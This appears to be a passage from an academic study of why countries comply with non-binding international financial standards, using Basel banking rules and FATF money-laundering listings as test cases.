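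If Drezner is right, non-binding guidance mostly records a bargain between large markets. A text backed by both the United States and the European Union should work even without legal force, and careful drafting would not make up for a lack of their support. To test this, a researcher has to establish whether the two powers agreed, and do so before looking at the outcome. Otherwise any failure can be blamed on a hidden disagreement. It would count against Drezner if a standard changed practice widely while the two openly opposed each other over it, or if both enforced a standard at home and pressed it abroad, yet most other countries only pretended to follow it. East Asia's capital ratios are some evidence against the theory, of the second kind, since the United States and the large European economies had all backed the Basel agreement.

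Ann Florini objected on Cato Unbound that Drezner "badly overstates his case" by giving companies, campaigners and smaller states almost no influence. His theory also depends on large markets being few. Drezner agreed on Cato Unbound that more great powers would mean more rival international bodies and more "forum shopping", in which governments choose whichever body suits them. He thought this might still turn out well if the rival bodies had to improve to attract members.

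### Reputation, investors and lenders

Simmons and Drezner attribute compliance mostly to power. Brummer (2010), in *How International Financial Law Works (and How it Doesn't)*, gives the rules themselves a larger role. Financial rules often favour some countries over others, so the losers have a reason to defect after agreeing. International lawyers had tended instead to see financial standards as a way to coordinate, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Brummer argues that three kinds of discipline discourage the losers from defecting.

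- Reputation: regulators need each other's help repeatedly, and one with a poor record of compliance will find it harder to build alliances later.
- Markets: investors and banks can demand better terms from a country they consider badly regulated, or avoid it.
- Institutions: the IMF and the World Bank can attach conditions to loans, and bodies such as FATF can review a country and criticise it publicly.

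Brummer's *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Financial Law* (2015), a chapter of his later book, accepts that a regulator could officially adopt a standard and then under-enforce or ignore it. Regulators still choose non-binding texts because they are easy to negotiate, with no need for lengthy ratification and little for heads of state to do. Brummer's remedy for weak discipline is more transparency, so that regulators bear the consequences of their own decisions. In Walter's terms, this lowers the monitoring cost.

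It is unclear how strong these forms of discipline are. In a review of the book for Jotwell, the law professor Bill Bratton accepted that reputation is a constraint but doubted that it is reliable. In the 1980s, American managers abandoned decades-old unwritten commitments to workers and creditors because their incentives had changed. A banking crisis can change a regulator's incentives just as suddenly. Market pressure is also unreliable, because investors who expect a bailout may tolerate mock compliance.

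Brummer's account implies that compliance should be better where a regulator needs foreign partners, where investors can see lapses, and where a lender or reviewer has something to withhold. If countries under none of these pressures complied just as well, the pressures would explain very little. If mock compliance continued after outsiders could easily see it, transparency would be a weak remedy.

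### Why governments may fall short without meaning to

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply with their international agreements. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this, and ask how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite assumption, that states break their word whenever it suits them, is equally impossible to verify. So they choose between the two according to which is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance.

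They justify their choice by arguing that reconsidering every commitment takes scarce time and expertise, so ministries usually follow the existing rule. Negotiators have also normally shaped an agreement to suit the countries that sign it, and governments feel some obligation to keep their promises. A country that falls short may therefore be doing so for some reason other than unwillingness.

One such problem is ambiguity. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Washington had imposed no official quota, so it was debatable whether it had broken the rules.

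Another is capacity. Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it only has to control itself, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must change how power companies and drivers behave, which takes laws, inspectors, scientific advice and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report it without technical help.

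Chayes and Chayes also warn against judging compliance at a single moment, since large economic changes take years. For example, Walter's count of countries that had adopted IFRS by 2003 leaves out most of the adoption, which came later. Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance either. An agreement can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, just as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

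This "managerial" view implies that failures should be most common where provisions are unclear, agencies are poorly resourced or the agreement is new, and that advice and money should reduce them. It would be undermined if capable governments broke clear rules after having plenty of time to comply. Japan's lenient treatment of its banks more than a decade after the 1988 agreement comes close to such a case, but the agreement defined capital loosely, so the managerial view can partly explain it.

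Incapacity is also easy to fake, as Walter pointed out, so a better test is to provide money and training and see whether enforcement improves. Even that test would not address the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that management works mainly for agreements that require little.

### Regulators who know each other

Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes how officials learn across borders. Slaughter places "horizontal networks among national government officials" at the core of world order (quoted in Turner, *The Financial Action Task Force*, 2015). Central bankers, competition authorities and police forces deal directly with their foreign counterparts. Some of these networks are informal, and others operate inside international organisations.

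In the 1990s, conglomerates that combined banking, insurance and securities trading were causing trouble for regulators who had each dealt with only one of these industries. *The Struggle for International Financial Standards* recounts how an informal group of regulators from all three industries began to work on the problem together. This led in 1996 to a Joint Forum of senior supervisors from thirteen countries. A US Treasury official explained that concerns about sovereignty ruled out a single global regulator, which left cooperation and the exchange of information.

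Networks might change practice because the officials who negotiate a standard often have to apply it. Chayes and Chayes cite the early meetings of the world trade agreement, which for most of a decade resembled reunions of the people who had drafted it. Breaking the rules would have embarrassed them personally. This is partly learning and partly reputational pressure, so the two explanations overlap here.

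The information-sharing agreements that Simmons had trouble explaining are roughly what someone who believes in networks would expect. But each regulator may also have cooperated because it would need a favour in return, and Simmons thinks this is what holds the agreements together.

If networks work, practice should change first in the agencies that take part, even when nobody threatens them. Change should be slower where it requires a new statute or the consent of a ministry outside the network. If participating agencies behaved no differently from similar agencies outside the network, that would count against the theory. The comparison is tricky, though, because competent agencies are probably more likely to join.

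### Rules that improve as countries try them

So far the standard itself has stayed fixed while countries learn to meet it. In what Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) call experimentalist governance, the standard changes too. The process has four parts:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress.
2. Local bodies choose their own methods.
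3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly and submit to peer review, which compares them with others that used different methods.
4. The participants revise the goals, measures and procedures in light of what they find.

In an international system, the "local" bodies can be national regulators. Suppose two countries interpret "risk-based" oversight of clinical trials differently. An experimentalist would find the difference useful, provided that both countries record how often patients come to harm, compare the figures, and rewrite the guidance if one approach works better. Someone who wants uniform rules would see the same difference as a failure. FATF's peer reviewers assess a country against the existing Recommendations, whereas reviewers in an experimentalist system might conclude that the standard was wrong.

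The argument for starting with vague goals is that nobody yet knows the right rule. Sabel and Zeitlin say in *Experimentalist governance* that in many areas officials cannot determine precise goals and methods in advance and have to discover them while solving the problem. An exact rule written too early may direct effort at the wrong thing. The 1988 capital agreement, which combined an exact ratio with loose definitions, had this problem to some extent.

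Chayes and Chayes add practical reasons for keeping commitments general. Governments will sometimes accept a general commitment when they would reject a precise one. Detail also creates loopholes, because a list of prohibited acts suggests that everything else is allowed, and only a few experts may understand a very long rule. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted with a very general promise to develop the capacity to resist armed attack. But they think a broad standard works better than detailed rules only if there is some confidence in the people who will apply it.

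Experimentalists should therefore expect little from vague principles alone. They predict improvement where countries also report results, compare them and revise the rules. It would be evidence against their view if several rounds of review passed without anyone changing a goal or dropping a poor method, or if only countries facing a penalty improved.

Reporting is the weak point. A government that hides bad loans from the IMF may also send flattering reports to its peers. Countries also learn very little from comparison if those with the worst results keep them private, as they could with the IMF and World Bank assessments.

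### How soft law may harden

Starting with a vague agreement is easier to defend if firmer obligations follow. Chayes and Chayes describe a common strategy of asking for little at first and more as experience grows. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required governments only to cooperate on ozone research, information and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons from 1986 levels by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end it entirely by 2000. European governments moved similarly on air pollution, from a general agreement in 1979 to limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

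All of these treaties were binding from the start, so their content became stricter but their legal form did not change. It is also unclear how much the weak first step contributed. Between 1985 and 1987, scientists became more certain about the damage to the ozone layer, and governments might have negotiated the protocol without it.

Non-binding texts can gain legal force in several ways. Legislatures can copy them into national law, and a Völkerrechtsblog article notes that Basel III often entered national law without much parliamentary debate. Courts may give weight to guidance that public bodies apply consistently. The article interprets a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case involving France's banking federation, as acknowledging that soft law might acquire legal force this way. A later treaty can also refer to a voluntary standard, as world trade law does with the Codex food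 standards.

The hardening of voluntary guidance into law doesn't by itself favour either explanation. Officials may legislate once they have learned what works, or regulators in a large market may insist on binding rules once they have decided what they want. The new law's content offers a clue, since it should correct specific problems that appeared while the guidance was voluntary if officials learned, and resemble the large market's existing rules if outside pressure forced the change.

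Researchers also risk looking only at successes. To estimate how often soft law hardens, they would have to also count the texts that stayed vague or were forgotten.

### Four questions that divide the three positions

The sceptical, pressure and learning positions can each be right about different countries, and sometimes more than one is right about the same country. For example, a bank supervisor may lack both trained inspectors and a minister willing to let a bank fail. But the positions imply different answers to four questions that evidence from particular fields can help to settle.

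| Question | Sceptics | Outside pressure | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does formal adoption change conduct? | Rarely, if the standard is costly to follow and hard to check | Yes, where outsiders can see lapses and make them expensive | Yes, but gradually, as officials gain skill and resources |
| Is a threat needed? | Yes, for any demanding standard | Yes, unless markets already reward copying | Usually not, because help and comparison do more |
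| Does precision help? | Yes, because it makes pretending harder | Yes, because investors and reviewers need something to check | Often only later, because an early rule may be the wrong one |
| Can general principles spread? | Mostly as words | Yes, if the largest markets agree on what they require | Yes, if countries report results and revise the principles |

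## Banking standards: whether formal adoption changes how banks are supervised

The Basel Committee has written two kinds of standard for the same supervisors. Its capital accords set numbers, such as the 8 per cent capital ratio of 1988, while its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision describe in general terms what a supervisor should be able to do. Neither is legally binding, but both have spread far beyond the committee's members. Banking is therefore a good case for testing whether formal adoption changes what supervisors and banks do, and whether an exact rule changes more than a general one.

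### How the 8 per cent ratio works

Under the 1988 accord, a bank sorts its assets into a few classes, each with a weight that represents its risk.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to businesses | 700 | 100% | 700 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,000 |

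The bank needs capital of 0.08 × 1,000 = 80, at least 40 of it in equity and published reserves. Suppose it has only 70, a ratio of 7 per cent. It could comply by raising another 10 from its shareholders, or by selling 125 of business loans and buying government bonds with the money, which lowers its weighted assets to 875 and brings the ratio to 70 ÷ 875 = 8 per cent. Whether the swap makes the bank safer depends on whether the weights reflect the assets' actual risks.

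Banks could comply with the Basel accord without becoming safer, because its risk weights often did not match the risk of the loans. Loans to sound and shaky companies had the same weight. A loan to a bank outside the OECD had a weight of 20 per cent if it fell due within a year and 100 per cent if it ran for longer, so lending 100 to a Thai bank required 1.6 of capital for eleven months and 8 for two years. Ortino's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who thinks the accord encouraged risky short-term borrowing and may have helped to bring on the Asian crisis.

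### Why the G10 agreed and a hundred other countries followed

The regulators who negotiated the accord wanted banks to survive losses and wanted to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting banks in strict ones. Ortino points out that these aims partly conflict, because each regulator also wants to protect its own banks, and the resulting compromises weaken the standard.

In a 1998 article cited by Lyngen (2012), the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors explained the accord mainly as a result of competition and called it "redistributive cooperation". In their account, American politicians wanted banks to hold more capital after the Latin American debt crisis, American banks objected to bearing the cost alone, and a common ratio passed some of that cost on to foreign rivals, above all in Japan. If this is right, American requirements would probably have risen without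 the accord, and its main effect was on countries that would not otherwise have raised theirs.

The accord then spread to countries that had no part in the bargain. Quillin notes that over 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had systematically promoted it. It became a standard that regulators "want to be seen to be enforcing". That phrase fits both the pressure explanation and the sceptical one, since a regulator who wants to be seen enforcing a rule may or may not enforce it.

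In *Compliance with International Soft Law*, the legal scholar Daniel Ho (2002) used data on 107 countries to compare those that implemented the accord with those that did not. Market forces explained part of the difference, and Ho takes this as support for the idea that countries comply to protect their reputations. One of the most robust results was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. Weaker evidence linked corruption and divided government to less implementation.

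Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to comply with the accord. This result matters most for the dispute between the learning explanation and its rivals. It fits Walter's argument about compliance costs and is evidence against one simple form of learning, in which a country's own crisis makes its government keener on the accord. It doesn't rule out that officials learned from one another.

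The finding about market pressure is less secure than it looks. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputes that market forces explain convergence in South Korea and Taiwan. These countries should be good examples of market pressure because they had no part in writing the accord and faced no outside coercion to adopt it. Ho was also explaining national decisions to implement the accord, which are weak evidence of how strictly supervisors later valued banks' loans. Walter's comparison of capital ratios with credit ratings gives us reason not to assume that supervisors were strict.

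### What the Core Principles ask of a supervisor

The committee published 25 Core Principles in 1997. After several revisions, the latest in April 2024, there are now 29. About half concern whether the supervisor is independent, can license banks and refuse unsuitable owners, inspects banks, and can force a weak bank to act. The others concern what the supervisor should require of banks, including capital, provisions for bad loans, control of large exposures, and audited accounts. The 2024 revision puts more emphasis on newer concerns such as climate-related losses and the resilience of banks' computer systems.

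The principles are worded loosely enough for regulators to interpret them differently. Under one of the original principles, which Demirgüç-Kunt quotes in a World Bank blog post, each bank should publish financial statements "that fairly reflect its condition". Thailand's regulator could have said that Thai Danu Bank's accounts met this standard while Singapore's regulator disagreed. Under the principle on capital, requirements should be prudent and suit the risks a bank takes, but the principle does not specify a number.

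Nobody can calculate compliance with a text like this, so the IMF and the World Bank judge it as part of their reviews of a country's financial sector. Under each principle, the committee lists more specific "essential criteria". The assessors read the country's laws, interview supervisors, bankers and auditors, and look at how supervisors have used their powers. They then grade the country on each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

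The assessment is a serious attempt to measure more than formal adoption, because a supervisor with an excellent statute but no inspectors should get a poor grade. But the visit is short, the people interviewed have reasons to describe their work favourably, and two teams of assessors may disagree about how much independence a supervisor needs.

### Whether countries with better grades have sounder banks

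Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested the grades against the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's risk by its Z-score, which is

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets.

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return would have to fall below the average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank. A bank that earns an average of 1 per cent on its assets, holds capital equal to 9 per cent of them, and has returns with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5.

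Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between a country's overall compliance with the Basel core principles and the Z-scores of its banks or of its banking system as a whole. None of the components of the compliance index had a robust link to banks' Z-scores either. In the working-paper version, *Basel core principles and bank soundness*, they concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the principles help keep banks sound.

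An earlier study with a third economist, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel 2008), had found one exception. Banks had better Moody's financial strength ratings, the kind Walter had used, in countries that complied better with the principles on information, which cover keeping proper records and publishing fair accounts. This held after the economists allowed for the general quality of a country's institutions, economic conditions, and the possibility that sound banks make compliance easier. Compliance with the other principles made no robust difference to ratings. The economists advised countries to give priority to the information principles.

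That exception fits Brummer's view that transparency accounts for much of the effect. But a rating agency depends on published accounts, so it may give a bank a better grade partly because it can see what the bank is doing, even if the bank is no safer. Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues got broadly similar results with Z-scores in advanced and emerging markets, which counts against this explanation. It is unclear why the larger study found no such relationship for the same group of principles.

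The null result doesn't show that supervision is useless either. The grades may be too rough to pick up real differences. The Z-score has a worse problem, because it comes from the banks' own accounts. Lenient rules on bad loans, like Thailand's, raise the score by inflating reported capital and smoothing reported profits. A country with poor supervision could therefore appear to have safe banks until they failed, which would hide any benefit of good supervision.

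These results are still weaker than a supporter of the Core Principles would have expected. The principles are meant to make banks sounder, and the IMF and the World Bank have spent years grading countries on them, but the grades predict very little about bank soundness. We can't say from this evidence that moving a country from "materially non-compliant" to "compliant" makes its banks less likely to fail.

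### Rules for giant banks in countries with small ones

The accords became much longer after 1988. Basel II, in 2004, let banks choose between standard risk weights and their own statistical models of risk. Basel III, the response to the 2008 crisis, added requirements for the quality of capital, overall borrowing, and minimum holdings of cash-like assets, as well as extra capital that supervisors can vary as credit grows. The committee wrote these standards for large international banks. The University of Oxford's *Developing countries navigating global banking standards* describes the puzzle of why countries with small banks that had never operated abroad were implementing them too.

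In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 collection covering eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, Emily Jones attributes the adoption of Basel standards to reputation and competition. A central bank may adopt Basel III to show investors and foreign regulators that it is modern and competent. A local bank that wants to open abroad may also press for adoption, because the host country's regulator will want assurance that the bank is properly supervised at home. Both motives can apply even when the rules don't suit the country. Some countries still diverged from the standards, and Jones explains the differences by how regulators, politicians and banks interact.

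Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) argue in *Mind the gap* that adopting the Basel rules unchanged brings substantial costs and risks, particularly for poorer countries. The University of Oxford's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* explains that these countries often have too few supervisors to check a bank's risk model. They may also lack the credit ratings or borrower records that such a model needs. Checking models that no local bank needs also leaves inspectors less time to deal with bad loans.

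Most of these countries adopted much less than they appeared to. Jones and Zeitz found in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* that implementation of Basel II and III outside the committee's membership was "shallow and highly selective". Few countries adopted the parts that let banks use their own risk models, or the parts of Basel III aimed at risks to the whole financial system. Regulators preferred Basel II's simpler standard risk weights.

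A regulator that openly leaves out a rule its staff cannot enforce is choosing sensibly and may well supervise better as a result, so not all of this should count as nominal adoption. Experimentalists would recommend roughly the same approach, but they would also want the results used to revise the standard, which nobody did. The problem arises when a government announces that it has "adopted Basel III" and outsiders assume it has adopted all of it.

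Jones and Zeitz tested three explanations for why some countries adopted more of the standards than others, including politics within the banking sector. Their sample had few countries, and they describe their simple regressions as proofs of concept, so their argument relies more on the case studies than on the statistics.

### The committee's reviews of its own members

The committee monitors its own members more closely. Since 2012 it has published reviews under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A team of reviewers compares a member's capital rules with the Basel text and judges how much each deviation matters. The team grades 14 components and then the rules as a whole, on the same four-step scale that assessors use for the Core Principles.

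A member can amend its rules during a review, and the reviewers then grade the amended version. These corrections are probably the best evidence that the reviews have an effect. If a regulator closes a gap soon after reviewers point it out, the review is the most natural explanation for the timing. The corrections also make the final grades harder to interpret, because "compliant" may mean that the rules matched Basel all along or that the regulator rewrote them during the review. Since the corrections are to rules, a country can still earn the top grade with a capital regulation that its supervisors apply leniently.

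By mid-2014 the Basel Committee had found Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada compliant, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). That December, the committee published assessments of the two largest markets, which found the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee*.

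The EU's rules met every minimum requirement in eight of the 14 components and most of them in four more, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*. The rules for banks that estimate credit risk with their own models were graded materially non-compliant. The treatment of losses on derivatives when the other party's credit weakens received the worst grade, non-compliant. The EU had exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge for these losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

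The committee had already warned the EU in October 2012, when it published a preliminary review of the draft rules while there was still time to change them. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* reported that the review found the draft materially non-compliant in two respects. Banks might hold too little capital against risky assets such as low-rated government debt, and the capital they did hold might be of poor quality. The final rules took effect in January 2014. By December, the committee rated the EU's definition of capital "largely compliant", according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework*. The EU therefore seems to have partly addressed the concern about capital quality, but it had not changed its credit risk rules enough to improve their grade.

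In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission defended itself by pointing out that the EU, unlike anyone else, applied standards designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks. That is a fair point about how much the EU had taken on, but a weaker defence of the two failing components, because the banks that build their own risk models and trade derivatives on a large scale are mostly big ones, and the EU was then home to 14 of the world's 30 most systemically important banks.

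The reviews publicly identified individual rules on which the EU, a large market, deviated from the Basel standards, and the EU put up with the embarrassment. In its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, the Basel Committee welcomed European commitments to converge, including limits over time on the favourable treatment of government debt, but it had no power to enforce them. Smaller members may have had more to lose from a bad grade than the EU did, as the pressure explanation would predict, but so few cases can only suggest this.

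### What the largest markets did when the last rules became expensive

The final parts of Basel III are a harder test, because the memory of the 2008 crisis has faded and the cost to banks is clear. The committee agreed most of them in December 2017. One is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its requirements by using its own models. The weighted assets it reports must be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 1,000 and the bank's models give 600, the bank must use 725, which raises its minimum capital at 8 per cent from 48 to 58. Another part, finished in January 2019, is a new method for measuring the risk that shares, bonds and derivatives held for trading will lose value. Members first agreed to apply these trading rules by January 2022, then postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

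In 2023 American regulators proposed a version stricter than the Basel text. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) estimates that it would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent across the affected banks, while Roland's *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026) gives a figure of 19 per cent. The proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A 2024 version would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent.

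The regulators tried again in March 2026, this time with a proposal that would lower capital requirements by 4.8 per cent for the biggest banks, 5.2 per cent for midsize ones and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. These figures combine the Basel rules with other changes, including a lower surcharge on the largest banks, so they do not show the effect of the Basel rules alone. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the proposal also drops the output floor. This change is less drastic than it sounds because banks would make one capital calculation instead of two, which leaves less need for a floor based on comparing them.

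The first of the package's three proposals covered the Basel rules for the largest banks. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve's meeting on the proposals, said in a statement that the first would "help us fulfill our commitment to the Basel III capital standards" (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

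The EU has applied Basel III, except for the trading rules, since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. EU law allows the Commission to delay or soften the trading rules if other countries deviate significantly. The Commission postponed them by a year in 2024 and by another year in 2025, citing the United States both times.

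That used up the European Commission's power to delay the rules, so in June 2026 it softened them instead. The rules are due to apply from January 2027, but until the end of 2029 any bank that would need more capital under them can multiply the new requirement by a factor that cancels the increase. Suppose a bank needs 100 under the old method and 125 under the new one. Its factor is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, and it still needs 100. A bank whose requirement falls to 90 keeps the lower figure. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) calls this factor "a key measure for maintaining a level playing field". It also loosens several other parts of the method, often on the ground that other countries have done so.

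For three years, a European bank can follow the new trading rules without holding any more capital because of them. This is very close to nominal adoption, but the EU published the formula, so it isn't mock compliance. Wider changes may outlast this relief. The Commission planned permanent amendments to keep pace with the United States (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). By 3 December, the Commission seemed likely to omit from them a discount for banks using the standard method, while dealers were lobbying for more credit for diversification (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

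The United Kingdom has also moved slowly. The Commission expects it to apply the standard version of the trading rules from 2027 and the version for banks that use their own models from 2028.

Simmons argued that other regulators copy the dominant market's capital rules because it is in their interest. That incentive spread a stricter standard in the 1980s, but in 2026 it is spreading a looser one, since a European bank that must hold more capital than its American rival loses trading business to that rival. The Basel text is precise enough for outsiders to put a percentage on each departure from it, which has helped them see this happening but has not stopped the departures.

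The retreat is only partial. American regulators expect capital to remain substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis even after the cuts, according to the OCC (2026), one of the three agencies behind the proposals. The crisis itself may account for much of that rise. Canada and Japan also did not wait for the United States. They had already implemented the trading rules by the time the EU first postponed them in 2024, although their banks compete in the same markets.

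## Money-laundering standards: whether public listing changes practice or only laws

The European Union could accept a poor grade from the Basel Committee because it had few consequences. A poor grade from FATF can put a country on a public list, and foreign banks may then treat customers from that country with suspicion. FATF's standards are no more binding than Basel's, so they are a good test of whether guidance needs to be backed by a threat, and of what the threat achieves.

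### From a poor evaluation to a public list

FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money, and later added nine on terrorist financing, as Turner recounts. Under the Recommendations, governments should make both activities crimes, require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments, and make sure the police can find out who really owns a company. FATF has only about 40 members, but nearly all other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards.

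A country reaches the list in several steps.

1. Assessors from other countries study its laws, visit it and draft a report, which FATF's members discuss before publishing it.
2. The assessors grade technical compliance with each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
3. They grade effectiveness separately, asking for instance whether prosecutors actually convict money launderers. FATF introduced this distinction when it revised its standards in 2012–13.
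4. A country with too many failing grades gets some time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF names it publicly.
5. Most of the countries that FATF names go on the "grey list", which describes the problems each has promised to fix. The "blacklist" is for more serious cases, and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures, as it has against Iran and North Korea.
6. FATF removes a country once it has dealt with those problems.

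Countries can no longer stay off the grey list just by passing laws. In *How to predict grey listing for money laundering failures*, the Basel Institute on Governance compared countries' grades with the grey lists from 2017 to September 2023 and found that listing was closely linked to low grades for effectiveness.

### How the list reaches a bank's customers

FATF has no sanctions of its own and relies on banks to impose consequences on listed countries, as Zerden (2022) points out in a review of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse. Morse explained how this works in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. National rules require banks to scrutinize riskier customers more closely but leave the banks to work out which customers are risky. Mistakes can be expensive; Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank's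 compliance staff can easily add the FATF list to the model they use to score risk.

Payments to and from a listed country may then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop serving it. The country's banks lose business and lobby their government for stricter regulation. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by migrant workers were important advocates of reform.

Walter described politics in East Asia in which weak banks had strong reasons to resist a costly standard and hardly anyone had strong reasons to defend it. Listing, by contrast, gives a well-organised industry a reason to want the standard, although the industry needs only enough reform to get the country off the list.

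### What listing did to terrorist-financing laws

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost between $300,000 and $500,000, and most of the hijackers' money moved through ordinary bank transfers that no bank flagged. At the time, fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime. Many governments passed laws against it soon afterward, but these often had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws. FATF published its first list of countries with weak controls under the present system in February 2010. Six years later, more than 100 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing.

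Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of this increase to the list. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. The listed countries then overtook the others. Morse estimates that a listed country has an almost 100 per cent chance of having a strong law after five years, against about 25 per cent for an unlisted one.

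Morse also describes listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt such a law. The two results are compatible if "eight times" refers to the rate at which countries adopt laws each month. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still have no strong law after five years, the share among countries that adopt them eight times as fast would be

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10,

so about 90 per cent would have one.

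This is much better evidence than a count of signatories because it has a baseline and a comparison group. The countries that changed most had started further behind. Countries where cross-border banking was important complied fastest, as the pressure explanation predicts. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to comply than some listed countries.

But FATF listed the countries with the worst grades, which had the most to fix, then told each of them what to fix and kept checking. Some of the effect may therefore come from the close attention rather than the threat. Advice alone seems an unlikely explanation, since unlisted countries also received evaluation reports that described their failings. The larger limitation is that the study measures only laws. A strong law was among FATF's demands, so we would expect even a government with no intention of prosecuting anyone to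 pass one.

### Whether listing costs as much as governments fear

Morse also found that international banks moved money away from listed countries. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) casts doubt on this finding, because the estimated effect depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. Among ten countries with complete economic data, cross-border bank lending falls by about 14 per cent after listing, but in a sample of well over a hundred countries there is no statistically significant fall. One possible reason is that banks can buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, so they have less need to judge a client by its country.

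A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, 2026), does find a loss. It estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss comes back after FATF removes the country from the list. The paper uses the exact dates on which FATF published its decisions, which makes it harder to blame the fall on an economy that was already deteriorating. This is probably the better estimate, but the disagreement isn't settled.

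Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the timing of FATF evaluations to study the effects of stricter anti-money-laundering policies. Trade between countries fell by 4 per cent on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent. A government that expects to gain investment has some reason to comply even if there were no public list.

The threat of listing can also work even if listing does little harm. A finance minister who believes that listing would drive away foreign banks will push for new laws, whether or not the belief is correct. The threat takes little effort to make, but it could weaken if several countries ignored it and suffered little.

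### Thousands of emails asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. If nobody knows who controls it, it is ideal for hiding stolen money, so FATF requires that authorities be able to trace its real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks its customer for identification.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested this by posing as customers. In 2010 and 2011 they sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Each email came from a fictitious consultant who wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the company confidential, and who asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant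 if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it required no identification. The firms didn't know they were being tested, so their replies are close to a direct measure of conduct.

Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent required no identification at all. The researchers also worked out how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. They received 616 such offers from 7,146 emails, so the answer is

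7,146 ÷ 616 ≈ 12.

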